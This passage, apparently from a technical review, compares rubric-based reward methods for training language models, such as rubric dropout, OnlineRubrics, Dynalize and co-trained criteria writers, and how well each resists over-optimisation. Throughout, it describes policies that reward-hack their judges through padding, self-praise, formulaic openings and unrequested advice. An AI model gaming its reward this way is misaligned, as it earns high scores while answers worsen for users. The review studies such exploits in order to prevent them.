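The comparison with a method called POW3R fits this reading. POW3R also changes the metric at every step, by giving extra weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differ most and recalculating those weights as the policy changes. On the medical prompts its late gold score was 27.0%, below the 28.2% for fixed criteria, and the training judge credited more criteria that the gold judge rejected than in any other run on those prompts. Yang and colleagues used a simplified version without the original's smoothing over time. Even so, the result shows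 that changing the metric at every step can worsen over-optimisation if it concentrates reward on the criteria the policy is learning to exploit.

Dropping criteria individually also has less effect than the number dropped suggests, because criteria in long rubrics overlap. One medical prompt asks at what age children commonly get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Of its 16 criteria, four concern the anatomical cause, and one of those requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity". If several criteria always receive the same verdict, the reward for satisfying them disappears only when all are dropped. At f = 0.5, the chance of that is 25% for two such criteria and 6% for four. In saved science answers, dropping half the criteria removed only about 20% of the variation in reward.

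Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording before training and drops each group as a unit, which raises the chance back to 50%. It beat ordinary dropout in all six combinations of domain and model size, by 0.8 to 2.8 points of late gold score.

### How far the evidence reaches

Almost every figure comes from a single training run. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter medical model, which Yang and colleagues trained twice with half its criteria dropped. One run had a late gold score of 26.2%, three points above the fixed-criteria run's 23.2%, and this is the figure in the table. The other had 23.1%. The largest medical gain is therefore no bigger than the difference between two runs with the same settings. The block dropout comparison has the same problem. Its largest gain, 2.8 points, is over the weaker of these two runs, and both block runs scored below the stronger one.

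The overall direction of the results is more convincing than any single number. Eleven of the twelve dropout runs in the table had a higher late gold score than the corresponding run with fixed criteria, and the other tied. The twelve runs share only six baselines, so one baseline that scored low by chance could inflate the gains in two comparisons. The gains of five to seven points on the science test are the hardest to attribute to chance.

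It is also unclear whether redrawing the criteria contributed much to these results. The 600 steps amounted to about 1.3 passes through the data, so for roughly the first 460 steps each prompt appeared only once, with one draw of its criteria. The gold scores peaked and began to separate within that period, before the system had redrawn many rubrics. Training up to then would have been almost the same if each prompt had been given a fixed random half of its criteria. None of the runs tested this, so the results support leaving criteria out at random more clearly than they support changing them at every step.

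Randomly omitting criteria also leaves their defects unrepaired, an objection that *RubricArmor* raises against such methods. A policy trained with dropout still earns reward for writing "ligament laxity", only less often. Averaged over draws, and before GRPO's rescaling, satisfying a criterion still earns a fixed reward, however easy the criterion is to satisfy. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the damage in medical training to this, because a policy can make up the reward lost on a missed decision by adding advice that nobody asked for.

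The paper trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on RubricHub's medical prompts, using a fixed weighted sum of the criteria as the reward. The model's score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on fell from 54.1 to 26.0. One of these physician-agreed criteria is whether an urgent referral is clear or buried in text. Changing the weights did not improve the second score (25.3), but giving credit only when a response met every criterion in a related group raised it to 34.9, with the same wording for each criterion.

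In a repeat of that training, most of the fall came within the first 50 steps. Yang and colleagues' gold judge graded medical answers on HealthBench's question-specific criteria, and its scores for their largest model kept rising until about step 240. That judge may therefore have missed damage that began much earlier.

In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested a more orderly way of scoring on part of a rubric. They sorted HealthBench's criteria into five classes, such as accuracy and completeness, and trained on one class at a time. Averaged over five runs, this beat the weighted sum at every model size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, by 0.011 to 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. The order of the classes affected the result. They attribute the gain to a clearer signal, because scores on one class differed more between answers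 (variance 0.16 to 0.20) than scores on the whole rubric (0.10). This can be only part of the explanation, because GRPO rescales scores to a common spread anyway. The five runs make the gain more reliable than most of the dropout results, but rubric scores can rise through reward hacking as well as through better answers.

### Unpredictable tests as an incentive

The idea of hiding the test to prevent gaming long predates language models. In 1830 Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service would study everything if they could not know which part of the field the examiners would choose. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models when this holds. In the model, a worker divides effort between two tasks and knows which is easier. The employer wants both done but does not know which is easier. If the pay scheme is public and rewards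 both tasks equally, the worker does only the easier one. Under the opaque scheme, a coin toss after the work is done decides which task pays more.

Suppose the harder task costs 20% more per unit of effort and only the task that wins the toss pays anything. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 4, their formulas give efforts of 0.23 on the easier task and 0.19 on the harder one. With a coefficient of 1, the efforts are 0.31 and 0.12. If the coefficient is below about 0.4, the worker ignores the harder task. The coin toss balances effort only because the worker dislikes the risk of having worked on the wrong task. A risk-neutral worker cares only about average pay, which is the same as under a public scheme that rewards both tasks equally.

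Ederer and colleagues prove that a public scheme is better for the employer if any of three conditions holds: the employer knows which task is easier, the worker is not risk-averse enough, or the employer cares too little about balance between the tasks. Designers of a rubric often can't tell which criteria are easy to fake, and they want balance. But the second condition holds for standard reinforcement learning. As in the averaging argument, the policy is trained to maximise average reward, so it behaves like a risk-neutral worker.

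Ederer and colleagues extend the model to many tasks, with the employer rewarding a random few. Rewarding fewer tasks strengthens the incentive to balance effort across them, much as a larger f might, but this too requires risk aversion. GRPO's rescaling is a weak substitute for risk aversion, since scoring slightly above the other answers on most draws can count for more than scoring far above them on one. Designers could create a stronger substitute by scoring each answer on several subsets and using the lowest score. Coste and colleagues used the lowest score from a group of reward models. Such groups reduce over-optimisation, although *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) notes that correlated errors can persist.

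*Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, makes a better case for secrecy. It studies companies that train models to do well on public benchmarks, and its evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter to society. If the evaluator publishes a fixed test, a developer has no reason to work on anything else. If it tests one task at random from a private set, the developer's best response is to maximise average performance over the tasks it expects might appear. A developer that overestimates what the evaluator knows will then prepare even for tasks the evaluator doesn't know about. The developer need not be risk-averse, because the benefit comes from its mistaken belief. A policy in training has no such belief. It learns from the scores it receives, and a criterion that is not on the list never affects a score.

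Even for developers, the benefit shrinks over time because each round of testing reveals something about the private set. Truong and colleagues prove an upper limit on the resulting loss that is proportional to kt/(kt + N), where k is the number of tasks revealed per round, t is the number of rounds and N is the number of tasks that matter. With N = 400 and k = 4, the limit reaches half its maximum after 100 rounds. Revealing fewer tasks per round slows this process but makes the scores noisier.

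In a simulation based on the benchmark MMLU-Pro, the loss kept growing over 200 rounds when the evaluator always drew from the same distribution, but it peaked and then shrank when the evaluator kept finding and filling gaps in its coverage. Finding the gaps requires information from outside the test, such as user reports of failures the test had not predicted. Rubric Dropout draws from the same list throughout, so it has no equivalent of this correction.

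## Having a model write new criteria from the optimiser's latest outputs

Because a criteria writer reads the policy's latest answers, it can add criteria that nobody had written, which leaving out existing criteria at random cannot do. In the methods below, the writer is a separate language model that does not change during the run, although some newer methods train it together with the policy.

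New criteria can make scores differ again when every answer passes the old ones, and they can stop a trick from earning reward. These two benefits are easy to confuse.

### Saturation and exploitation

A rubric is saturated when nearly all of the policy's answers satisfy it. GRPO uses only the score differences within a group, so a group of 16 answers that all score 1.0 provides no training signal. A nearly saturated group can do harm, because GRPO divides these differences by the group's standard deviation, which is then tiny. If 15 answers score 1.0 and one scores 0.9, the lower-scoring answer gets an advantage of −3.9 and the others get +0.26. The advantages would be the same if the gap were 0.5, so one mistaken verdict on a minor criterion can cause a full-sized update.

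Exploitation is a different problem, in which scores still vary but outputs score higher for the wrong things, such as padding or self-praise. It can happen even when scores are far from the maximum.

Any new criterion that about half the answers meet will end saturation, even if it has nothing to do with quality. A criterion removes an exploit only if it lowers the scores of the answers that use the exploit. *EvoRS* (2026) discusses both problems and concludes that a reward must be checked on the answers the policy writes during training, because accuracy on a fixed test set does not rule out either one.

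To tell the benefits apart, an experiment needs to keep the criteria fixed in one run and track quality throughout training, not only at the end, with a gold judge or another outside measure. If quality in that run levels off, the new criteria may be helping by restoring differences between scores or by covering things the old rubric left out. If quality falls while the training score rises, the policy is probably exploiting the fixed criteria, and the experiment should test whether new ones reduce the fall.

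### Does every fixed rubric miss something?

*CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024) proves that for every fixed rubric, some true reward has zero correlation with every weighted sum of the rubric's criteria. That reward need not be complex, although the survey by Chen and colleagues describes the result as showing that fixed rubrics struggle to approximate complex reward functions.

Suppose a rubric for the fever question has two criteria, naming a medicine and stating a dose. An answer that does both is useful, and one that does neither but sends the parent to a pharmacist is acceptable. An answer that does only one is dangerous. If all four kinds of answer are equally common, half of those that name a medicine are good, and so are half of those that don't. The same is true of stating a dose, so no weighting of the two criteria predicts quality.

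The proof represents each criterion as a list of its verdicts on every possible answer, with the average verdict subtracted from each. With n criteria, these lists span at most n dimensions. If there are more than n + 1 possible answers, the space of all lists that average zero has more than n dimensions, so it contains a nonzero list at right angles to every criterion. That list is the reward the rubric misses, because lists at right angles have zero covariance. The published proof doesn't state how many answers this requires or ensure that the constructed reward averages zero. Both gaps are easy to fill, because a language model can write far more answers than any rubric has criteria.

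The theorem is correct but is little help in judging whether a rubric is good. The missed reward may be one nobody wants, and a rubric written for a purpose will usually correlate with that purpose. The theorem also covers only weighted sums. In the fever example, a third criterion, that the medicine and dose appear together or not at all, would predict quality perfectly.

The result also applies to generated criteria. An answer's total score is a single number however the system computes it, so it counts as a rubric with one criterion. Some true reward is therefore uncorrelated with that score, whether the criteria came from a fixed list, a model that wrote them for that prompt, or a human expert. A run that changes its criteria at each of 1,000 steps uses 1,000 scoring functions, which is still a finite set, so some true reward is uncorrelated with all of them.

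Gupta and colleagues only conjecture, informally, that a model can escape over-optimisation by adding criteria as new tasks arise. The model would have to find criteria that correlate with the reward that existing criteria miss, and the theorem doesn't show how it would recognise them. Their experiments don't test the conjecture. *CARMO* writes criteria for each prompt before scoring, not in response to a policy in training, and mainly measures how well the resulting judge agrees with existing labels. On the hard chat comparisons in RewardBench, a test for reward models, accuracy rose from 0.804 to 0.824 with GPT-4o and fell from 0.799 to 0.780 with GPT-4.

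### Comparing current answers with a control

OnlineRubrics, a method from Rezaei and colleagues, draws new criteria from pairs of answers, one from the current policy and one from a control. The control is either the model before training or the policy from the previous step. o3-mini writes the criteria, with instructions to base each one on something in one of the two answers and to look for signs of gaming, including switches between languages that might confuse the judge. Overlapping criteria are merged and their weights combined. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, applies the new criteria before the policy updates, so a trick that o3-mini detects can lose its reward in the same step.

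One of their examples is a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers mention this and get full marks, although one adds the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide and the other adds a true but irrelevant detail about solubility. A new criterion could separate them.

The theoretical argument for the method is a limit on how far an incomplete rubric can misdirect training. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria, some of which the rubric contains and the rest of which it omits. Then

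‖g_true − g_rubric‖ ≤ S · (total weight of the missing criteria)

Here g_true and g_rubric are the average directions in which the two rewards would push the policy's parameters. S is the root-mean-square size of the gradient of an answer's log-probability, and the total ignores the signs of the weights. The limit holds because the two rewards cannot differ by more than the missing weight. The published proof has an equals sign where only "at most" is true, but the conclusion stands. If the fever rubric lacks its criteria on drinking (weight 2) and organisation (weight 1), the limit is 3S. Adding the drinking criterion lowers the limit to S.

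This works only if the new criterion belongs to the true objective and has the right weight. If the writer also added an irrelevant criterion worth 3 points, the limit would rise to 4S, higher than before any additions. The judge's verdicts must also be correct. When Rezaei and colleagues compared several judges with human annotators on expert criteria, the average area under the ROC curve was 0.77, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The argument therefore covers missing criteria but not a policy that exploits the judge's mistakes. It also ignores GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

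The model may write irrelevant criteria. In the paper's figure, the criteria generated for a question about making a cyclohexane compound include several about a protein's role in protecting neurons. This may be a mistake in the figure rather than in the training data.

Rezaei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and report gains of up to 8 percentage points over human-written rubrics alone. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a judge to compare a model's answers with another model's, and the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval corrects for judges' preference for longer answers.

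| Training criteria | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Held-out human rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 55.4 |
| Human-written rubric | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 61.0 |
| The same, plus fixed general requirements | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 59.4 |
| The same, plus criteria from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 62.9 |
| OnlineRubrics, control from before training | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 62.7 |
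| OnlineRubrics, control from previous step | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 63.2 |

The largest gain, from 46.4% to 55.0% on AlpacaEval, shrinks to 2.4 points with length control, and the fixed general requirements do almost as well on the length-controlled score. Training on the human-written rubric alone raised the ordinary AlpacaEval score by 16 points but didn't change the length-controlled one. Much of the improvement on AlpacaEval probably comes from longer answers. The gain of about 4 points on Arena-Hard is harder to dismiss on these figures, because the fixed requirements achieved only a third of it.

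It is also unclear how much the updating contributed. Criteria written from single answers, which the model produced before training, achieved most of the gain on held-out human rubrics. The comparison doesn't include a run that wrote its criteria from pairs once and then froze them, which would have settled the question.

Rezaei and colleagues tracked scores on held-out prompts ten times per pass through the data, but they used the same judge that trained the policy, so the scores would also have risen if the policy had learned to exploit that judge. They report verdicts from a different judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, only as win rates for the trained models. In their analysis, 7.7% of the new criteria fall in a group about holistic evaluation and gaming, while other large groups cover reproducible steps or practical advice. The results are therefore better evidence that the new criteria made the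 rubric more complete than that they removed exploits.

### Keeping the criteria that separate the answers

DR Tulu (Shao et al.) deals with saturation by keeping only the new criteria that best separate the current answers. It stores them in a separate buffer for each prompt. GPT-4.1 writes the criteria after reading all the answers in the group and the search results behind them, so it has more information than the policy had when writing any one answer. GPT-4.1-mini then scores each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion, and the system ranks the criteria by the standard deviation of these scores.

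For a criterion scored only 0 or 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 when half the answers meet it, 0.33 when one in eight does, and 0 when all or none do. The ranking therefore favours criteria that split the group evenly, which helps against saturation but causes a problem with exploits. A negative criterion against copying retrieved passages ranks high while half the answers copy. Once training has eliminated the copying, no answer triggers the criterion and the system deletes it. Copying then goes unpenalised until the criterion-writing model detects it again.

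A criterion that splits the answers evenly may also have little to do with quality. Giving such criteria extra weight, as POW3R does, made over-optimisation worse in Yang and colleagues' medical runs. DR Tulu is partly protected against this because it keeps applying the criteria written before training.

Shao and colleagues compared training with and without the evolving criteria on three outside benchmarks covering health questions, scientific literature and general research reports. Removing the evolving criteria lowered the average score by up to 2 points, and the gap widened during training. The benchmarks use rubrics that people wrote or checked, so this is a better test than tracking the training judge's score. But they measure overall quality rather than how often answers copy their sources, and Shao and colleagues attribute the widening gap to new knowledge that the policy finds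 and the criteria then reward. The result is therefore evidence that evolving criteria improve coverage, and perhaps that they restore score differences, but not specifically that they remove exploits.

Shao and colleagues also replaced both the writer and the judge with Qwen3-8B, the model the policy started from. After 1,000 steps, the average over four benchmarks had risen by 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 when the GPT models were used. Progress therefore doesn't require a stronger model, although this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the evolving criteria from that of the rest of the training. They also found that a higher training reward did not necessarily go with better benchmark results.

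### Rewriting the judge's whole prompt

*Toward Evaluative Thinking* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) introduces Meta Policy Optimization, which revises the judge's entire scoring prompt. At regular intervals, a second model receives a sample of the policy's answers, the judge's scores and the current prompt. It first checks whether the scores are accurate and whether the policy has found a loophole. For each sampled answer, it then drafts a revised prompt that adds criteria, describes existing ones in more detail, or changes the scoring scale. Finally, it merges the drafts into one prompt, which the judge uses until the next revision.

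Kim and colleagues explain the benefit with a model in which the judge sorts answers into groups and gives every answer its group's average true reward. A coarse judge puts a decent essay and an excellent one in the same "good enough" group, and revising the prompt splits that group. The judge's scores are imprecise but correct on average within each group. The model therefore describes saturation well, but it cannot represent an exploit, where a group of answers scores higher than its average true reward.

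In the main experiment, a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to write argumentative essays. Qwen2.5 models with 32 or 72 billion parameters served as judge and reviser. The system revised the judge's prompt after every ten batches of 64 essays, 40 times in all. The prompt gained criteria and wider scoring ranges, so the reward rose partly because the maximum possible score rose.

After training, GPT-4o compared 10,000 pairs of essays from the different models. With the 72-billion-parameter reviser, models trained with revised prompts beat those trained with a fixed prompt, whether it was the original, one based on expert criteria, or one that another program had optimised beforehand. Because this comparison came only at the end, it can't show whether the fixed prompts stopped producing useful score differences or the policy exploited them. A larger judge improved the essays more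 than a larger reviser did, which suggests that the judge's ability limits how much the essays can gain from better instructions.

### Catching an exploit during training

The clearest evidence on exploits comes from Dynalize, a method whose main reward is a preference model rather than a rubric. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) kept that model fixed and had a language model, GLM 5.2, write penalties for bad habits that the preference model seemed to reward. Every five steps, GLM 5.2 receives 32 recent answers, their scores, and whether each scored above or below its group's average. It looks for faults in the high-scoring answers and must find a fault in at least two groups before proposing a penalty. A smaller model then checks every new answer against the active penalties, and each penalty that applies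 subtracts 0.5 points.

They trained a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters for 200 steps, once to reply as a counsellor and once to write short stories. In counselling, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60% when the policy trained on the reward model alone. With Dynalize, it rose in the same way at first, until a penalty covering the habit began to reduce it. This was probably the penalty added at step 47, which penalises opening with filler and lists "Okay, so" as an example. The filler penalty was still active at the end of training because the behaviour never disappeared completely.

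A single "Okay" does no harm, as Baldo and colleagues point out, but the same opening in most replies is a sign that the policy has found something the reward model scores highly regardless of context. The case also supports *RubricArmor*'s objection that a new trick earns reward until the writer detects it.

Baldo and colleagues tracked quality on outside benchmarks throughout training. MindEval scores simulated counselling conversations from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench scores stories from 0 to 100.

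| Reward | MindEval, best | MindEval, step 200 | EQ-Bench, best | EQ-Bench, step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

With the reward model alone, benchmark scores peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising, which shows over-optimisation. The penalties raised the peak and made the fall about 60% smaller on both tasks. The higher peak is the most important result because slower optimisation alone could not have produced it. But quality still declined by the end, so the penalties reduced over-optimisation without preventing it.

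GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties and judged the benchmarks, so the scores may partly reflect its own biases. These are unlikely to explain the whole gain in counselling, because two other judges rescored the conversations and found gaps between the runs of 0.46 and 0.64 points late in training, compared with GLM 5.2's 0.45. No other judge rescored the stories. The counselling improvement was also mostly in style. Late in training, the runs differed by 1.14 points on whether replies sounded natural and not formulaic, but by only 0.19 on clinical accuracy.

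The list of penalties shows two weaknesses in how Dynalize manages them. Dynalize retires a penalty when no answer in a step triggers it, much as DR Tulu deletes a criterion that no longer separates answers. In the story task, it added a penalty for excessive length at step 25 and had to add it again at step 45. Dynalize also checks for duplicates, yet five of the 20 counselling penalties concern explanations that the patient did not ask for. When several of these are active, a reply can be penalised more than once for the same habit, which could discourage helpful explanations.

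Baldo and colleagues also tried to correct the reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs of answers, in which a high-scoring answer without the known bad habits was marked as better than one with them, and trained a new reward model. When the policy trained on this model alone, its benchmark scores again rose and then fell. A further run with penalties revealed mostly different bad habits from the first run. Correcting for the known habits once was not enough, because the policy developed new ones.

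## Training the criteria writer together with the policy

Some newer systems train the criteria writer with reinforcement learning alongside the policy, so it can learn which criteria help with the policy's current answers.

The usual reason for training the criteria writer together with the policy is saturation. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) argues that as a policy improves, its answers to the same prompt become closer in quality, until general criteria no longer separate them.

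But the writer's output needs a score too, and nobody has a list of correct criteria to compare it with. The systems therefore reward the writer for a measurable property that good criteria tend to have. That property is a second proxy, and the writer can learn to exploit it just as the policy can exploit the first.

### What earns the writer a reward

The criteria writer is most often rewarded for criteria that separate the current answers, which is also how DR Tulu ranks its criteria. In DynamicRubric, a criterion earns p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that satisfy it, so even splits again earn the most. Suppose seven of eight answers to the fever question name the warning signs, and four of the eight end with a question to the parent. The warning-signs criterion earns 0.11 and the closing-question criterion earns 0.25. Reversing every verdict would leave both rewards unchanged,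 as the paper points out, but would push the policy in the opposite direction.

To try to correct this, a system can instead reward criteria that a checker accepts as valid, that agree with a trusted ranking or rubric, or that help the policy improve an answer. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) looks for weaknesses by comparing answers the policy writes with and without seeing the rubric, and adjusts the criteria to what the policy can currently do.

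### EvoRubrics: two adapters on one model

In *EvoRubrics*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) built the criteria writer and the policy from one Qwen3 model with 4 or 8 billion parameters. Each role has its own adapter, a small set of extra weights, while the underlying model stays fixed. The writer receives only the question, so it can't tailor its criteria to a trick in a particular answer. It adapts only through its rewards.

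In each step, the policy writes four answers and the writer produces four rubrics of about ten criteria each. DeepSeek-V3.2 scores every answer on every rubric, which gives a four-by-four table. An answer's reward is its average over the four rubrics. A rubric's reward is the average of four measures:

- *Separation:* the standard deviation of the four answers' scores.
- *Diversity:* how much the criteria differ from one another in meaning.
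- *Alignment:* DeepSeek-V3.2's rating of how closely the rubric resembles one that physicians approved for the same question.
- *Constructiveness:* how much the answers improve, by the physicians' rubric, when the policy revises them with the new rubric in view.

The last two tie the writer to human judgement, which separation can't do. If one rubric scores the answers 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 and another gives them the same scores in reverse order, both receive 0.22 for separation. Their average is 0.6 for every answer, so the policy learns nothing from them.

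Ding and colleagues trained on 4,000 questions from HealthBench and tested on 1,000 harder ones, again with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge. They added a second medical test, a chat test (MT-Bench, scored from 1 to 10) and an instruction-following test (FollowBench). The table shows the smaller model's results, in per cent except for MT-Bench.

| Training | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | MT-Bench, first turn | FollowBench |
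|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 56.0 | 7.82 | 47.8 |
| Physicians' rubrics, fixed | 27.8 | 42.2 | 6.04 | 32.5 |
| OnlineRubrics | 8.0 | 38.7 | 6.40 | 23.7 |
| Trained writer with physicians' rubrics | 36.6 | 60.5 | 7.74 | 53.9 |
| Trained writer without them | 34.0 | 41.7 | 6.55 | 34.5 |

Without the physicians' rubrics, the system gained almost as much on HealthBench but fell below the untrained model on the other three tests. Training on the fixed rubrics had the same effect, so it can occur without a trained writer. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment only once. OnlineRubrics collapsed to 8.0 here but reached 37.7 with the larger model, where the trained writer's lead over the fixed rubrics was also smaller, at 42.3 to 38.3.

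They also tested the writers on RubricBench, a set of 1,147 pairs of answers with human preferences. When a judge used the writers' rubrics, its agreement with people rose from 48.9% of pairs before training to 51.9% after for the smaller model, and from 50.0% to 52.4% for the larger. Guessing would give about 50%. The test is hard, since rubrics from the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached only 53.0%, but these results are little evidence that the writers had learned what people prefer.

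### EvoRubric: one model in both roles, with a checker

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in the similarly named *EvoRubric*, used one set of weights for both the policy and the criteria writer, with a different prompt for each. The model first writes eight answers to a question. It then reads them, along with a fixed base rubric and any criteria stored from earlier visits to the question, and proposes four sets of new criteria. Unlike Ding and colleagues' writer, this one can respond to the policy's latest answers.

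A frozen copy of the starting model, called the meta-verifier, rejects criteria that are factually wrong, impossible to check, redundant or trivial, or that reward length or an arbitrary style. GPT-OSS-120B then grades the answers on the criteria that remain. The writer's reward for a set has three main parts: the share of criteria that the meta-verifier accepted, the share of accepted criteria on which the answers differ, and the correlation between this set's scores for the eight answers and the average scores from the other sets, with negative correlations counted as zero. The system multiplies the second and third parts by the first.

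Suppose the writer proposes five criteria, the meta-verifier accepts four, three of those separate the answers, and the correlation is 0.5. The reward is 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.8, before small penalties for things like too many criteria. The correlation term discourages a set that ranks the answers backwards, because its scores would correlate negatively with those of the other sets. It can't detect an error that all four sets share, which could well happen when one model writes them all after reading the same answers. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't establish correctness.

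Each answer's reward is its score on the base rubric, plus half its score on the stored criteria and half its score on the new ones, minus a penalty for excessive length. The system adds the criteria from the set with the highest correlation to the store, which holds up to ten per question, and drops those that no longer separate the answers. Finally, it updates the shared weights in a single step, using advantages calculated separately for answers and rubrics.

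Guan and colleagues trained separate models for medicine, writing and science, with three runs each, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the tests. With 8 billion parameters, EvoRubric averaged 56.3 on five benchmarks, compared with 53.2 when an untrained copy of the model wrote the evolving criteria, 52.9 with fixed rubrics and 48.3 before training. With 14 billion parameters, EvoRubric beat the best baseline by 2.1 points.

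The clearest evidence for training the writer comes from HealthBench. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 45.1 with a trained writer, but 41.6 when Guan and colleagues removed only the writer's reward. Using GPT-4.1 as an outside writer gave a score of 42.3 and cost about $186 per run, so better criteria are a stronger reason to train the writer than lower cost.

Three annotators checked the stored criteria for 20 medical questions. With the meta-verifier, the share of invalid criteria rose from 1.1% after the first pass through the data to 5.1% after the fourth. Without it, the share rose from 12% to 39%, and factual errors were the most common problem. On a second medical benchmark, the model trained without the meta-verifier scored 47.8, below the untrained model's 49.3.

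The annotators also compared answers to 50 medical questions without knowing which system had written them. They preferred EvoRubric's answer on 48% of questions and the answer from the version with GPT-4.1 as criteria writer on 38%, a difference that could easily be chance. They clearly preferred EvoRubric's answers for conciseness (68% to 14%), but not for factual correctness (42% to 44%) or completeness (36% to 46%).

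### What anchors the writer

Training a criteria writer requires a reference that doesn't change as the writer does. Ding and colleagues used physicians' rubrics, and Guan and colleagues used a frozen model's judgments of which criteria are valid. The choice of reference largely determines whether training adds outside information or reuses the model's own preferences.

DynamicRubric uses rankings to train its criteria writer. The writer reads eight current answers and writes weighted yes-or-no criteria, which a frozen judge also applies to seven older answers from a dataset called Nectar. The writer gets a higher reward when the resulting scores match Nectar's ranking of those older answers. It isn't shown them, so it can't tailor criteria to them. GPT-4 produced that ranking, so it is independent of the policy but not a direct record of what people want.

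The trained policy, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, won 67.1% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval, up from 38.5% before training. A policy trained on fixed rubrics from a 235-billion-parameter model won 58.5%. The three policies ranked in the same order on three other writing and chat benchmarks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged these tests, and DynamicRubric stayed ahead when GPT-4.1 judged them instead. Tencent deployed a model trained this way in WeChat Search after a trial in which users searched more and stayed longer. The trial provides evidence that doesn't depend on a language-model judge, although engagement is another proxy for quality.

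RACE has the weakest anchor. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, designed it to deal with saturation. They first measured the problem in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that alternated between 50 steps of training as the policy and 50 as the criteria writer. On 100 fixed prompts, the share of groups in which all answers received the same score stayed between 27% and 32% up to step 800, then rose to 44% at step 1,000. The average on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 to 61.0 in the second half of training.

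RACE looks for groups of answers whose scores hardly differ. If the answers are also nearly identical, it leaves the group out of the policy's training. If the answers vary, it attributes the similar scores to the rubric and stores the highest- and lowest-scoring answers for training the writer. It then rewards the writer for widening the score gap between those two answers, relative to the old gap.

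The old rubric and judge determine which answer counts as better. If they scored a confident wrong answer slightly above a cautious right one, the criteria writer gets more reward for widening that gap. When the old scores are exactly tied, a tie-breaking rule sets the order arbitrarily. Near-ties made up about 5% of the pairs that Chen and colleagues analysed.

RACE still averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks covering mathematics, code, reasoning and knowledge, compared with 71.3 for fixed 50-step phases and 71.0 for fixed rubrics from GPT-4.1. It limited saturation but didn't eliminate it. Scores were identical in 24.5% of 32,653 groups, with no upward trend, but the average spread of scores within groups shrank from 0.073 to 0.064. These groups came from RACE's own training, so the 24.5% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 44%.

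*EvoRS* revises the reward using the policy's recent answers and their scores. Every five steps, GPT-5.4 examines them, diagnoses a fault in the reward, and proposes several repairs. These can change the criteria, how the judge scores them, or the formula that combines the scores. The system tests each repair on the same answers and keeps the current reward if none improves on it. GPT-5.4 carries notes from one revision to the next, building up a written record of what worked.

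Allowing only the criteria to change during training lowered the score on CoSER, a role-play benchmark, from 65.7 to 61.2. Using the final reward from the first step lowered it to 60.6, slightly below the untrained model's 60.9. This is good evidence that, at least in role-play, revising the reward during training can help in ways that a well-developed fixed reward cannot. In writing, the same two restrictions lowered the score by only 0.4 and 0.7 points.

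### Why some systems take turns

When the writer and policy learn at the same time, each adapts to a version of the other that is about to change. A simple game shows how this can make training unstable. One player adjusts x to raise the product x·y, and the other adjusts y to lower it. If both move at once with a step size of 0.1, their distance from the balance point at zero grows by about 64% every 100 steps. If they take turns, each responding to the other's latest move, the distance stays bounded. A writer and a policy aren't direct opponents like this, but they face a similar problem because each is adapting to something that keeps changing.

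Alternating training also makes it easier to tell what caused a change. Rubric-ARM alternates between training a rubric writer and a judge on human preference labels. A wrong verdict could come from a poor rubric or from a judge that misapplies a good one, and keeping one model fixed lets the other learn from a consistent signal.

DynamicRubric also alternates, training the writer on the current policy's answers and then the policy on the updated writer's criteria. In the second round, the updated writer improved the policy more than the previous writer did on all four writing and chat benchmarks. Training the writer further on the first policy's answers could make the writer worse. RACE instead starts training the writer when too many groups have uniformly high scores, and returns to training the policy when the writer's reward stops improving. Replacing these triggers with fixed phases,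 with the rest of RACE unchanged, lowered its benchmark average from 73.0 to 71.3.

None of this shows that simultaneous updates fail. EvoRubric changes the policy and the criteria writer in a single update and improved in all its runs. Ding and colleagues update the policy's adapter before the writer's, but both updates use scores from before either change, so they are effectively simultaneous too.

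### How a trained writer can fail

Rewarding separation discourages criteria that are easy to pass, because a criterion that every answer meets earns no reward. Such criteria can still appear. In RACE, every answer scored at least 0.8 in about three quarters of the groups, as did every answer in 95.5% of the groups with identical scores. Chen and colleagues conclude that the answers had come to satisfy every criterion, but a lenient judge would produce the same figures, and their judge had only 1.7 billion parameters.

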